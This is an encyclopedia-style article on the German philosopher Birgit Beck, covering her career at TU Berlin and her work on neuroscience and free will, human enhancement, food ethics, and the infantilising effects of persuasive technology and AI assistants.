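# Birgit Beck, philosopher of ethics and technology at TU Berlin

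## Who is Birgit Beck, and what has her career been?

Birgit Beck is a German philosopher who became junior professor and head of the unit for ethics and philosophy of technology at Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin). She wrote her dissertation on whether brain research should change how people think about themselves. Since then she has published on bioethics, food, technology and artificial intelligence.

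Most of this work belongs to applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with particular practices. Bioethics is the branch that covers medicine and the life sciences. A long-standing topic in bioethics is human enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or genetic methods to improve human capacities beyond treating illness. Philosophy of technology is the study of what technology is and how it shapes human action, knowledge and values. Beck also draws on philosophical anthropology, the study of what kind of being a human is. German writers often discuss this in terms of the *Menschenbild* ("image of the human being"), a general conception of what people are, including whether they are free and responsible.

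These fields overlap a good deal. In their introduction to the *Handbuch Technikphilosophie* (Gutmann, Wiegerling and Rathgeber, 2024), Mathias Gutmann and Klaus Wiegerling count the effects of a technology on human self-understanding among the most important subjects in the philosophy of technology. They mention implants and prostheses, and add that people are influenced by their hopes for a technology as well as by the devices already in use. Beck's starting point, brain research and the image of the human being, was therefore already close to the philosophy of technology.

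### Education and work before Berlin

There is little public information about Beck's early career. She completed her dissertation in 2011, according to Markus Christen's review *Birgit Beck (2013) Ein neues Menschenbild?* (2015), which appeared in a German journal of medical ethics. Mentis published the dissertation in 2013 as a 315-page book. Its title translates as "A new image of the human being?", and Beck's answer was no. Christen doesn't name her supervisor or the university that awarded the doctorate. The profiles published by her later institutions and publishers don't mention her first degree, its subjects or where she took it. She later did research in Münster.

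The University of Münster's page *Birgit Beck* lists Beck as a former member and connects her with one project, the Centre for Advanced Study in Bioethics. The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public funder of academic research, paid for the centre under a programme for advanced study in the humanities and social sciences. The dates on the page, January 2014 to September 2018, are those of the project's second funding period, and Beck may have worked there for all or only part of that time. The university gives no job title for her.

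During these years, Beck probably wrote "Conceptual and Practical Problems of Moral Enhancement", which appeared in the journal *Bioethics* in 2015. The German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE), a documentation centre in Bonn, lists it among the introductory readings on its page *Moral enhancement*. Moral enhancement means using biomedical or technical methods to make people morally better, and the debate about it soon leads to an older dispute over which traits make a person moral. DRZE gives the author only as "Beck, B.", which is too common a name to identify her, but the date fits, and so does the subject, since Christen reports that her dissertation already dealt with enhancement.

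### The post in Berlin

Beck was at TU Berlin by February 2020. That month Metzler, a Springer Nature imprint, published Beck and Kühler's *Technology, Anthropology, and Dimensions of Responsibility* (2020), and the publisher's note describes her as "Assistant Professor (Juniorprofessorin)" and head of her unit at TU Berlin. The note doesn't give the year of her appointment, and neither does *Birgit Beck*, an undated profile by Falling Walls, a Berlin organisation that runs science conferences. TU Berlin's press published a book she co-edited in 2019, which suggests she started earlier, though university presses also publish outside authors.

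A *Juniorprofessur* is a fixed-term German professorship for early-career scholars, introduced in 2002 as a second route to a full chair. On the older route, a scholar writes a *Habilitation*, a second large thesis after the doctorate, often while working as an assistant to an established professor. Junior professors skip that stage, and within a few years of the doctorate they teach, supervise doctoral students and direct their own research. The position usually lasts six years, with an evaluation about halfway through. Junior professors get a permanent post only if their position has a tenure track or they win a chair elsewhere.

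Those time limits make her present title harder to determine. A normal six-year term that was already running in February 2020 would have ended by early 2026. In 2024 the publisher of *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, which she edited with Heinrichs and Friedrich, described her as "professor for Ethics and Philosophy of Technology" at the same institute, without the word "assistant". This may reflect a permanent appointment, or it may be a looser translation, because junior professors in Germany commonly use the title of professor. She certainly held a post at TU Berlin in 2024, but it is unclear whether it had become permanent or what position she has held since.

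Beck's title in English-language profiles is "Head of Department", which suggests a larger unit than the German *Fachgebiet*, a teaching and research unit built around one professorship. Hers belongs to the Institute of History and Philosophy of Science, Technology, and Literature. Falling Walls lists her research interests as the ethical and social implications of technological innovations, including biotechnology.

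The Berlin Ethics Lab, led by the philosopher Sabine Ammon, is a second group at TU Berlin working on the ethics of technology, and is easy to confuse with Beck's. It brings ethical questions into engineering projects while the engineers can still change the design. The lab and a working group of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities produced a booklet on responsible AI, Ammon, Beck and colleagues' *KI als Laboratorium?* (2020). Beck co-wrote one of its essays, on what people mean by "ethical AI", with Aljoscha Burchardt of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Ammon is the only author listed as a member of the academy's working group, so Beck took part as a guest.

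### Teaching

According to the publisher's note of 2024, Beck researches and teaches in four areas: ethics and philosophy of technology, bioethics, animal ethics and food ethics. Animal ethics is about what people owe to other animals, and food ethics is about the moral questions in producing, buying and eating food.

In 2018 Beck published *Essen und Verantwortung* ("Eating and Responsibility"), the fifth in a series of philosophical booklets edited by Axel Gelfert and Thomas Gil. Its subtitle refers to the consumer's complicated exit from "gastrosophical" immaturity, gastrosophy being the philosophy of eating. German readers will recognize the allusion to Immanuel Kant, who in 1784 defined enlightenment as humanity's exit from its self-incurred *Unmündigkeit*, the condition of a minor who cannot yet speak for himself. Beck applied the phrase to buying and eating food. Her later work on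 technology returns to the worry that adults may end up in the position of minors.

Beck edited *Kursbuch Bioethik* with Jens Kurreck in 2019. Its title suggests a link with teaching, since *Kursbuch* can mean a coursebook, though it ordinarily means a railway timetable.

### Collaborators

Beck has edited more books with other people than she has written alone. Michael Kühler, her co-editor on the 2020 volume, was then a *Privatdozent* at the University of Münster, meaning he had completed the *Habilitation* and could teach there without holding a chair. They may have met through the Münster centre, but this is not in the publisher's note.

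Beck's most frequent collaborator is Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs, who works on ethics in the neurosciences at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large public research centre in western Germany. They edit a book series together and produced *Neuro-ProsthEthics* with Orsolya Friedrich of the FernUniversität in Hagen, whose research group studies new kinds of human-machine interaction. Heinrichs also wrote a chapter for a collection that Beck edited alone in 2026.

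The other two editors of the series are Bruno Gransche and Janina Loh. Gransche works at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and contributed the chapters on current trends and on technical autonomy to the handbook by Gutmann and colleagues. In 2024, Loh was affiliated with the Stiftung Liebenau, a social welfare foundation.

### The series Techno:Phil

The four of them edit *Techno:Phil – Aktuelle Herausforderungen der Technikphilosophie* ("Current Challenges in the Philosophy of Technology"), a series that Metzler publishes in German and English. They say in the series description that they want to examine both technology and people's enthusiasm for it or rejection of it, and to pass criticism back to engineers and into everyday life. The book by Beck and Kühler, which has thirteen chapters on responsibility, was the first volume.

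Later volumes have varied widely. In the second, *Feminist Philosophy of Technology*, Loh and the Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh collected fifteen chapters on subjects from robots and reproductive medicine to art and law. The tenth, Jacqueline Bellon's *Technik sozialisieren?* (2024), is a single-author book on socially appropriate behaviour in technical systems.

Volume nine, *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, by Heinrichs and colleagues, is closest to the subject of Beck's dissertation. It starts from situated cognition, a family of theories in which thinking depends on the body and its surroundings, and in some versions partly consists of processes outside the head. In the introduction, Heinrichs contrasts this with "intracranialism", the view that everything mental happens in the brain, or at least that facts about the brain are enough to explain behaviour. He thinks intracranialism was a tacit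 assumption of much neuroscience in the 1990s, and that the philosophers who argued over free will in those years mostly overlooked the tools people think with.

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can serve as memory. If so, tampering with the notebook seems like tampering with the mind. Neil Levy drew that conclusion in 2007, arguing that the moral reasons for or against interfering with such an aid are on a par with those for or against interfering with the brain. Critics objected that every tool of thought would then become a moral matter, and that medical ethics would lose distinctions it needs.

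Heinrichs has two replies. First, Clark and Chalmers had already proposed criteria for telling a mere tool from a real extension of the mind, and later writers refined them. Second, two things can both matter morally and still differ in important ways, for instance because one of them is inside the body. His example is a device whose maker stops supporting it, which is a common nuisance with an ordinary gadget but a serious problem with an implant. The second reply is stronger because it holds even if the criteria fail. It leaves open how much the difference should matter in a given case. Other chapters discuss such cases, including who owns a neuroprosthesis and who is to blame when a doctor's judgement depends on a device. Beck helped to edit the book but has no chapter in it, so these positions can't simply be attributed to her.

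By 2026 the series had reached at least volume eleven, the number Goodreads gives for Beck's latest collection, *Imaginationen eines besseren Lebens?* ("Imaginings of a Better Life?"). According to its subtitle, the book is about humans, technology and animals in literature. Heinrichs and Sandra Scholl, a researcher at DRZE, contributed a chapter on self-perfection, enhancement and fiction. DRZE's page *Sandra Scholl, M.A.* lists the chapter and names Beck as the volume's editor.

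### Main publications

- 2013: *Ein neues Menschenbild? Der Anspruch der Neurowissenschaften auf Revision unseres Selbstverständnisses* (mentis), the dissertation of 2011.
- 2015: "Conceptual and Practical Problems of Moral Enhancement", *Bioethics* 29(4), under the name "Beck, B." in the DRZE reading list.
- 2018: *Essen und Verantwortung* (Logos).
- 2019: *Kursbuch Bioethik* (Universitätsverlag der TU Berlin), as editor with Jens Kurreck.
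- 2020: *Technology, Anthropology, and Dimensions of Responsibility* (Metzler), as editor with Michael Kühler.
- 2020: "Alle reden von ethischer KI – aber was meinen sie damit?" ("Everyone talks about ethical AI, but what do they mean by it?"), with Aljoscha Burchardt, in *KI als Laboratorium?*
- 2024: *Neuro-ProsthEthics* (Metzler), as editor with Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs and Orsolya Friedrich.
- 2026: *Imaginationen eines besseren Lebens?*, as editor.

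## Does neuroscience require a new image of the human being?

In the 2000s, several prominent German brain researchers argued that their findings had refuted free will and that people would have to think of themselves differently. Beck wrote her dissertation about this claim. The dispute ran in newspapers and popular magazines as well as in academic journals. The neurophysiologist Wolf Singer, the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth and the psychologist Wolfgang Prinz were among the best-known sceptics about free will.

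### The German debate over free will

Much of the evidence came from an experiment that the American physiologist Benjamin Libet ran in the early 1980s. Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and to note on a fast-moving clock when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, that began about half a second before the movement. People reported the urge only about a fifth of a second before the movement. The brain seemed to be preparing the movement before the person had consciously decided to make it.

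The sceptics concluded that unconscious processes cause our actions and that the conscious decision comes too late to make a difference. On this view, the conscious mind is like an onlooker who makes up good reasons for what the body has done. According to *Warum Zweifel am omnipotenten Erklärungsansatz der Hirnforscher begründet sind* (2005), a critic's article in the Frankfurt university magazine *Forschung Frankfurt*, the sceptics also inferred that words for mental states properly apply to the brain itself, and that people deceive themselves when they think reasons, rather than brain states, cause their actions.

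Singer concluded that people should stop talking about freedom. This had consequences for the law, because German courts may punish offenders only if they are guilty, meaning that they can be blamed for what they did. Singer and Roth argued that if nobody could ever have acted differently, the state should stop using guilt as a ground for punishment and concentrate on protecting the public and treating offenders. In *Homo Neurobiologicus*, a volume from a 2012 conference, the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung, a Bavarian political foundation, contrasted the image of the human being as a subject, on which the social and legal order has rested since the Enlightenment, with that of a mere structure of neurons.

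Some brain researchers made milder claims. In *Wider die Beschreibbarkeit des Menschen*, the theologian Christina Aus der Au quotes some who regard acts of will and freedom of action as natural processes and invite scholars in the humanities to help them draft a new *Menschenbild*. But anyone who calls freedom of action a natural process accepts that it exists, which most philosophers could agree with, though few could agree with Singer.

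Compatibilist philosophers replied that people act freely when they act on their own reasons and could respond to better ones, even if every step has a physical cause. On this view, brain activity that comes before a decision does not threaten freedom. Others objected that a wrist movement made for no reason reveals little about decisions that people think over for weeks. Libet himself believed that people could still veto the movement at the last moment. *Neuromythologien*, an essay from Heidelberg, accepts the progress of neuroscience in its own field and criticises only popular neuroscience's claim to a new *Menschenbild*. The evidence has also weakened since Beck wrote. In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues showed that the readiness potential could come from random fluctuations in brain activity that cross a threshold, rather than from a decision already made.

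"A new image of the human being?" was already a stock title when Beck used it for her book. Singer had used it for a book of conversations in 2003. A 2006 commentary on a manifesto by eleven leading neuroscientists was also called *Ein neues Menschenbild?*, and Roth used the phrase as the subtitle of the 2008 article *Homo neurobiologicus*.

### Beck's answer

Beck concluded that neuroscience does not establish a new image of the human being. In a two-page review that seems to be the only one, Christen goes through her book chapter by chapter but reports her conclusions more fully than her reasons.

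Christen asks whether *Menschenbild* is a precise enough term to guide such a debate. *Image of man and bioethics*, a paper on the use of the term in German bioethics, raises a similar doubt. It says the concept has too many dimensions to justify rules of conduct, though discussing it can reveal hidden assumptions. Christen thinks Beck reduces the problem by dividing the question into concrete ones about the mind and the body, free will, responsibility and enhancement.

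In her introduction, Beck commits herself to naturalism to keep her philosophy in contact with the empirical human sciences. Christen explains that she means only that there is no mental substance separate from the body, of the kind Descartes believed in, and adds that most philosophers would now agree. This naturalism doesn't imply that neuroscience can explain everything about people. But it makes her task harder, because someone who believes in an immaterial soul can dismiss the sceptics' conclusions by rejecting their view of the mind. Beck agrees with the sceptics that there is no such soul, so she has to show that their conclusions don't follow from this.

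The second chapter deals with the mind-body problem and free will. Without a separate mental substance, mental states may be identical with brain states, be functions that the brain carries out, or depend on the brain even though neuroscience can't fully describe them. Christen calls the chapter an excellent summary of these debates, but he doesn't say which position Beck prefers or whether she is a compatibilist. She may not have needed to decide, because philosophers worried that natural causes leave no room for freedom long before anyone could record brain activity, and brain research gives them another example of such causes.

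If a "genuinely new" image of the human being must be one that nobody has held before, then neither materialism nor determinism qualifies, however much evidence brain researchers find for them. But an old view can become much better supported, and people who had rejected it would then have to change their minds. Beck's subtitle refers to the neurosciences' claim to revise our self-understanding. To reject that claim, she has to show both that the sceptics' conclusions are old and that the findings don't support them.

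The third chapter covers practical questions, beginning with criminal responsibility. Christen finds Beck's treatment of it reliable but doesn't report her view. German law already excuses offenders who, because of a serious mental disorder, could not understand that an act was wrong or could not act on that understanding. Brain research can help courts identify these offenders. To do away with guilt altogether, researchers would have to show that nobody ever has these abilities, and a study of wrist movements is far from sufficient evidence for that.

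### A new blow to human pride?

In 1917, Sigmund Freud wrote that science had dealt three blows (*Kränkungen*, or insults) to human self-love. Copernicus had moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin had placed humans among the animals, and psychoanalysis had shown that the ego is not master in its own house. Some participants in the German debate thought brain research had added another. In the magazine *Gehirn & Geist* in 2006, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger described the *Kränkung* as the emotional burden that comes with new knowledge about ourselves, including the discovery that cultural evolution is itself part of nature.

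Beck's fourth chapter is about this "neurobiological *Kränkung*". The findings she discusses include evidence that people have a limited capacity for autonomy and that influences they don't notice affect their behaviour. She denies that such findings amount to a new blow. One of her reasons, Christen reports, is that neuroscience is part of a much older scientific disenchantment of the world, the sociologist Max Weber's term for the loss of belief in mysterious powers. Perhaps this disenchantment as a whole is a *Kränkung*, but in Beck's view current brain research adds no significant new form of it.

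This reason isn't enough by itself. Darwin also came late in the history of disenchantment, yet Freud counted his theory as a separate humiliation. Beck needs to show that brain research has revealed nothing both new and humbling. She can plausibly say this of determinism. The findings on unconscious influence are harder to dismiss because they threaten freedom even as compatibilists understand it. People who are often wrong about why they act may follow their own reasons less than they think.

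But psychologists had already discovered this without brain scanners. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Beck can therefore defend her claim that brain research delivered no *new* blow. Whether people feel hurt by what they read about the brain is a separate question that only surveys or experiments could answer.

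### Christen's verdict

Christen liked the book more for its breadth than for its answer, which he had expected. He writes that few books at the time gave such a comprehensive overview of the main points, especially for the German-speaking debate. He also credits Beck with clarifying a notoriously vague discussion.

His minor complaints are that some phrasing in the opening is stilted and that the fourth chapter digresses into embryonic stem cells and xenotransplantation (transplanting animal organs into people), which don't quite fit. His more serious criticism is that Beck takes the science mostly from secondary literature already familiar to philosophers. He wanted her to draw more on the original research, so that readers could find current results. This is a real weakness in a book about what brain researchers are entitled to claim, since philosophers may have simplified the experiments.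 It matters less for her conceptual arguments, such as her point that a natural cause need not rule out freedom.

Christen suspected the debate had already passed its peak, and he noticed a certain "neuro-fatigue" after the exaggerated claims. He still thought technology might unsettle human self-understanding in new ways as information technology and the life sciences converge. His examples were the mass analysis of neurological and genetic data in projects such as the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, and machines that act more and more autonomously thanks to neuroscience. Beck's conclusion was about the brain research of her time, so it doesn't rule out this possibility. She later wrote about how talk of AI affects people's view of themselves.

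The older dispute also continued. The publisher's description of Roth's later book *Über den Menschen* still names philosophers as the main opponents of a revised *Menschenbild*.

### Enhancing children

Beck's third chapter also covers neuro-enhancement, the kind of enhancement that acts on the brain, as when a healthy student takes Ritalin to concentrate.

Beck argues against a general ban on parents giving such drugs to healthy children. She would judge each use separately, by the same standards as other ways parents influence their children. One of her reasons, Christen reports, is that parents' decisions can already harm children irreversibly without any new technology. On this view, a stimulant would raise the same questions as intensive gymnastics training: how much the child gains, what the risks are, and which options stay open later.

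The strongest objection is that drugs work on a child whether or not the child cooperates. Bayertz, Beck and Stroop (2012) discuss it in *Künstliches Glück?* ("Artificial Happiness?"), a review of eleven books on enhancement and the good life. They take it from the philosopher Roland Kipke, who points out that a tablet works without any inner activity from the person who swallows it. A child who learns the violin, by contrast, has to practise, and can also resist, lose interest or discover a love of music.

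However, the objection doesn't separate drugs from all other parental influence. Parents also choose a child's diet, bedtime, first language and neighbourhood, and these shape the child without much cooperation. The analogy therefore still holds, but better for some kinds of influence than for others. A concentration pill is closer to a special diet than to violin lessons, so music lessons are the wrong example for parents who want to defend it.

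A further difficulty is that people have much less experience with the effects of years of medication on healthy, developing brains than with schools and diets, though Beck's approach can take account of this as a greater risk. Another is that her point about irreversible harm shows that such harm isn't unique to enhancement, but could equally be a reason to supervise parents more strictly.

The analogy also doesn't rule out every ban. Societies forbid some parental conduct outright. Since 2000, for example, German law has given children a right to an upbringing without violence, and parents can't defend a particular slap by arguing that it did good. A legislator could likewise ban a particular drug if it were dangerous enough, or if doctors and parents under competitive pressure couldn't be trusted to judge individual cases. Beck's argument works best against a general ban on enhancement.

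### Happiness, authenticity and morality

Beck kept writing about enhancement in Münster, where the Centre for Advanced Study in Bioethics was publishing her working papers by 2012. In their review, Bayertz and his co-authors ask whether drugs could be a shortcut to happiness. They find that the answer depends on a theory of happiness, which most writers on enhancement never state.

Hedonists measure happiness by the balance of pleasure over pain, so by their standard a pill that reliably lifts the mood makes people happier. Almost none of the authors under review accept pure hedonism. Many appeal to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies perfect but illusory experiences, which most people supposedly wouldn't want to enter for life. On the main rival theories, happiness consists in fulfilling one's informed desires or in having objective goods such as health and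 friendship. A good mood from a pill doesn't guarantee either, but it might help a shy person make friends. Bayertz and colleagues say that the drug then provides better conditions for happiness and isn't strictly a short cut. They also report doubts about whether the available drugs do much for healthy people.

Some critics say that happiness from a pill would be inauthentic. Beck (2013), in *Authentisches Glück?* ("Authentic Happiness?"), replies that the same worry arises about older methods of self-improvement, and that "authentic" has at least two meanings. In the pre-reflective sense, people are authentic when they act spontaneously, like a musician absorbed in playing. Beck thinks such absorption can be necessary for the musician's happiness but isn't sufficient, because some troubles go away only when a person thinks about them. In the reflective sense, people are authentic when they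 have examined their traits and wishes, identify with them, and didn't acquire them through manipulation by others.

The philosopher Wayne Sumner lets the person concerned decide whether they meet the reflective standard. Beck sees why, since outsiders can be presumptuous, and telling depressed people that they misjudge their lives may only add guilt to their misery. But she objects that if there are no outside standards, a person who is unsure whether a wish is authentic has nobody to ask for advice. The problem is worse for children, whom her paper doesn't discuss in this connection. Parents help form the standards by which a child will later judge what they did, so a grown child's approval is weak evidence that the drug, or the gymnastics, was right.

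Beck later wrote an English-language chapter with Barbara Stroop on the ideas of well-being and authenticity behind objections to mood enhancement. *Conceptual and practical problems of moral enhancement* (2015), which is probably hers, contributes to a debate in which some transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, consider moral enhancement urgent because technology is becoming more dangerous. The article starts from the disagreement among philosophers and scientists about what moral enhancement means, what its prospects are and how to evaluate it. This disagreement matters in practice because researchers would need to settle what counts as moral improvement before they could say whether an enhancement had worked. For example, a drug that increased empathy might make people kinder to their friends but less fair to strangers.

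## Can helpful technology make adults less responsible?

In 2020, Beck moved from drugs meant to improve people to devices and apps with the same aim. Her chapter "Infantilisation through Technology" is about persuasive technology, which the American behaviour researcher B. J. Fogg defined in 2002 as interactive computing systems designed to change people's attitudes or behaviour without coercion or deception. *Do Persuasive Designs Make Smartphones More Addictive?* (2021), a study of Chinese university students, still quotes his definition. A familiar example of persuasive technology is a watch that reminds its owner to stand up and walk around.

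Such a watch works much like a nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised that term in 2008 for ways of steering people's choices without forbidding any option or noticeably changing economic incentives, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. Beck reports the usual view that persuasive technologies are nudges people give themselves to reach their own goals more efficiently. She thinks they may have a serious drawback even when they work.

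### The argument

Beck calls the drawback infantilisation. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People use persuasive technologies as nudges for themselves, and get guidance from them on what to aim for as well as on how to act.
2. Children need such guidance because they can't yet care for themselves or work out on their own what to do.
3. Average adults have developed these abilities, so other people hold them responsible for their own lives, and they hold themselves responsible.
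4. To guide adults constantly in this way is to treat them as if they still lacked these abilities.
5. Adults who live with such treatment may use their abilities less, and they and others may stop seeing them as fully responsible.
6. Therefore, persuasive technologies may weaken adults' standing as responsible people, even while helping them to reach their goals.

The comparison with children is the easiest step in Beck's argument to doubt, because adults take advice from doctors, cookbooks and tennis coaches without becoming childish. Beck needs to distinguish this from infantilisation, and she suggests a way when she writes of "normative and practical guidance". An alarm clock only helps its owner get up at the hour she has chosen. The argument is stronger against a sleep app that also sets the owner's bedtime and grades her every morning, because the app takes over part of the choice.

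The idea of infantilization also combines two possible harms. *Autonomy of the Nudged*, an overview of objections to nudging, uses the word for a loss of ability, in which people may get worse at deciding for themselves if others keep arranging their choices. Beck is also concerned with how adults regard themselves and one another. An adult whom everybody talks to like a child has reason to complain even if she remains as capable as before. A contribution on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, makes a similar distinction in the debate over nudging and human dignity, where dignity can mean respect for people's own decisions or protection from humiliation. Experiments can detect a loss of ability, but they can't settle the moral question of whether a device demeans its users.

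### The Persuasive Mirror

One of Beck's examples is the Persuasive Mirror, which Ana Andrés del Valle and Agata Opalach developed at the consultancy Accenture. It is a screen that works as a mirror. The system collects information about the user's habits, such as diet and exercise, and alters the reflection to show how they will probably affect the user's appearance. Beck compares it to the portrait in Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, which shows its subject's moral decline while he stays young and beautiful. The user's reflection also gets worse while his self-image presumably stays much the same.

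Suppose a man of fifty eats and drinks a lot, and the mirror shows him bloated and grey at sixty. His doctor could have given him the same forecast, but the mirror repeats it every morning in a form meant to alarm him. Its designers have assumed that health and looks should decide how he eats and drinks, though he may care more about long dinners with his friends. Parents sometimes frighten a small child with pictures of rotten teeth because the child can't yet follow the reasons for brushing, but the man can follow reasons and could weigh the forecast against the dinners.

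The mirror might also help him do that. People easily ignore harm that is ten years away, and a vivid picture can make them take it seriously. The philosopher Andreas Spahn, whom Beck quotes, places persuasion between argument, which is ethically harmless but often fails, and manipulation or coercion, which often work but are hard to justify. Where the mirror falls in this range depends partly on whether its designers are honest about the forecast. If they exaggerate the damage to motivate him, they deceive him, and by Fogg's definition the mirror is no longer persuasive technology.

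Beck is also suspicious of the ideal of life behind such products. She cites Gary Wolf, a co-founder of the self-tracking movement Quantified Self, who took it for granted that these devices make people thin, rich, happy and smart. She remarks that this is bad news for scholars, followers of Epicurus and anyone else content with a quiet, unathletic life. Nyholm (2025), in *Ethics of Behaviour Change Technologies*, describes a smartwatch commercial in which a couch potato meets sportier versions of himself. In its closing slogan, "there's a better you in you", the advertisers assume that the sportier versions are better.

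### Two accounts of autonomy

Delft Design for Values' *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025) distinguishes three senses of autonomy: control over one's actions, freedom from interference, and the ability to give reasons for what one does. A man who follows his watch's instructions still controls his movements, and nobody interferes with him. But he may lose the habit of asking why he lives as he does, which is closest to what Beck fears.

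She assumes that her argument holds whether autonomy is individual or relational. On individualist accounts, people are autonomous when they examine their own wishes and act on those they endorse. In Harry Frankfurt's version, people want things and also have wishes about what to want. If an app sets the goal and evaluates the result, its user has less occasion to reflect in this way.

On relational accounts, people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships with others, so dependence isn't a defect in itself, and an app might be one more source of support. But Catriona Mackenzie, a leading relational theorist, also counts people's sense of their own authority over their lives as part of autonomy, and this sense depends on recognition from others. Constant correction can undermine it. Unlike a step counter, a friend who nags can at least listen to an explanation and change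 her mind.

In a blog post, 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, uses Mackenzie's account to argue that technology can support autonomy in one respect and restrict it in another. For instance, a glucose alarm may let a person with diabetes travel alone but make her less confident in judging her own symptoms. Beck's assumption is therefore plausible on both accounts, but on the relational one she also has to consider what else the device makes possible.

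### Don't users choose these tools?

Paternalism in the strict sense means overriding people's will for their own good, so tools that people freely choose and can easily switch off are not paternalistic. Adults who buy a fitness tracker, for example, haven't had their will overridden. *Hell is Paved with Good Intentions* (2024), a paper on manipulative interface design, makes this point about a health intervention, arguing that the participants decided autonomously and consented before they gave up some autonomy.

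But people can also infantilise themselves. In his essay on enlightenment, Kant describes how convenient it is for people to have a book that understands for them, a pastor who has a conscience for them and a doctor who judges their diet for them. He thought that people who lived this way had mostly chosen to, and he blamed them for it. So people may bring about the condition Beck fears by consenting to it.

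Consent can also be weaker than it looks. Beck notes that advertisers want people to think "All the others have it, I need it too" before they ask whether they need the product. If a health insurer gives a discount for tracker data, people who refuse to share it pay more. 4TU's *Giving up on autonomy in the name of autonomy* (2025) discusses AI productivity apps, which companies advertise as improving efficiency, organisation and creativity.

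Getting help can also be responsible. A novelist who blocks the internet every morning knows her weakness and has planned for it. She chose her goal and can explain it, so Beck's argument hardly applies to her. It applies more to someone who accepts a preset target of ten thousand steps a day and couldn't say why.

Laura Specker Sullivan, a philosopher who writes about persuasive technologies, thinks that well-being matters as well as autonomy, and that the ethics of such a technology depends on the circumstances and reasons for its use, not only on how it influences people. A smoker who quits with an app may gain years of life, which can easily outweigh some dependence on the app. Beck has identified a possible drawback of these tools, but she would need a further argument to show that it usually outweighs their benefits.

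### Freedom and human weakness

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology who also discusses the Persuasive Mirror, doubts that autonomy is the right ideal. In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), he argues that technologies always help shape what people perceive and do. He prefers to speak of freedom because he thinks "autonomy" suggests a moral subject unaffected by outside influences, whereas people become who they are by interacting with those influences.

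Beck replies that freedom is just as complex and ambiguous, especially when Verbeek takes the concept from Michel Foucault and Martin Heidegger. Readers could also confuse it with freedom of the will, which is even more complicated and isn't what he means. This is a fair objection to his choice of word, but his more important point is that influence isn't in itself a loss. Relational theorists accept this and still speak of autonomy. If Beck does the same, she has to show that the mirror leaves people less room for reflection than other influences do, not merely that it influences them.

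The effect will vary from user to user. Beck cites Verbeek's own observation that people can use the same technology in different ways, which makes its effects hard to predict. For example, one man might follow the mirror's prompts while another covers it with a towel.

Beck also questions why so many people assume that adults need this much help. One reason is psychological research on biases and other limits of human rationality. She suspects that another is an older idea, the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen's 1940 description of man as a *Mängelwesen*, or deficient creature. Gehlen thought that humans lack the instincts and specialised organs of other animals and need technology and institutions to survive. Beck objects that writers often rely on this view without giving evidence for it. But defenders of persuasive technology can argue their case without Gehlen by pointing to the many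 people who want to stop smoking and fail.

### Brain data, food and the consumer

Beck had already written about nudges in a chapter for Ach, Lüttenberg and Nossek's *Neuroimaging und Neuroökonomie* (2015). Neuroeconomics is the study of brain activity during economic decisions. The chapter's title, "Customers who showed this pattern of neural activity also bought…", imitates the recommendations in online shops, and its subtitle is a question about nudging through neuroeconomics.

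In *Essen und Verantwortung* (2018), her booklet on food, Beck discusses the responsibility of consumers. She adopts a list from the philosopher Thomas Mohrs, who holds eaters responsible for their own health and pleasure, their children, the local food supply, the public health system and the rest of the world. She then asks whether people who fall short are simply guilty of what Kant called laziness and cowardice.

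Beck thinks the structure of society is also to blame. Some tastes form in the womb, before anyone can choose. Advertisers exploit people's biases, and labels needn't mention the gelatine that producers use to clarify some juices and wines. Global harms have so many causes that it is hard to say who is responsible for what, and most people think eating meat is too normal to need justifying. Yet politicians and companies blame "autonomous" consumers for scandals such as the horsemeat sold in cheap lasagne. Beck concludes that these obstacles make it harder, but not impossible, for consumers to become mature.

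In the 2018 booklet, Beck argued that consumers are less autonomous than industry likes to claim. This fits awkwardly with her argument in the 2020 chapter that average adults are autonomous enough for constant guidance to be a problem. The two positions are compatible if maturity is an ability that people have to practise. Beck opens the booklet with Kant's remark that people can't use their own understanding because nobody has ever let them try. Shoppers could practise with better labels, but not with an app that chose their food for them.

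The distinction is still unclear. Beck is sympathetic to traffic-light labels, which show how much sugar, salt and fat a product contains. A phone could show the same labels, and her later argument applies to it only if it also sets the goal or keeps score.

### Experiments with AI assistants

Whether people lose abilities that they stop using is an empirical question. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports three randomised experiments, two on mathematical reasoning and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 participants in total. People did better while they had an AI assistant, but when the researchers took it away after 10 to 15 minutes, they performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The loss of persistence is especially relevant to Beck, because people who want to run their own lives have to keep going when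 something is difficult.

However, these assistants helped with problems and didn't try to change anyone's habits. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), which comes closer to persuasive technology, participants discussed news with an AI system that argued about what was true. They believed less misinformation afterwards, but didn't learn to recognise it themselves and relied increasingly on the AI to confirm their judgements. The study's measure of independent thinking stayed at around 7 per cent.

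Both studies support the premise that help can weaken people's own abilities, at least for a while. A session of a few minutes can't show what years of use would do. The design of the tool also matters. The 2026 paper cites an earlier experiment in which practising maths with GPT-4 made high school students worse at working alone, but a version built to guide them step by step partly prevented this. Neither study examined how people choose their values or whether they felt less responsible. To test that part of Beck's claim, researchers could give some people a health coaching app for a year, then ask both them and a group without it whom they blame when they lapse.

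### Responsibility in the rest of the volume

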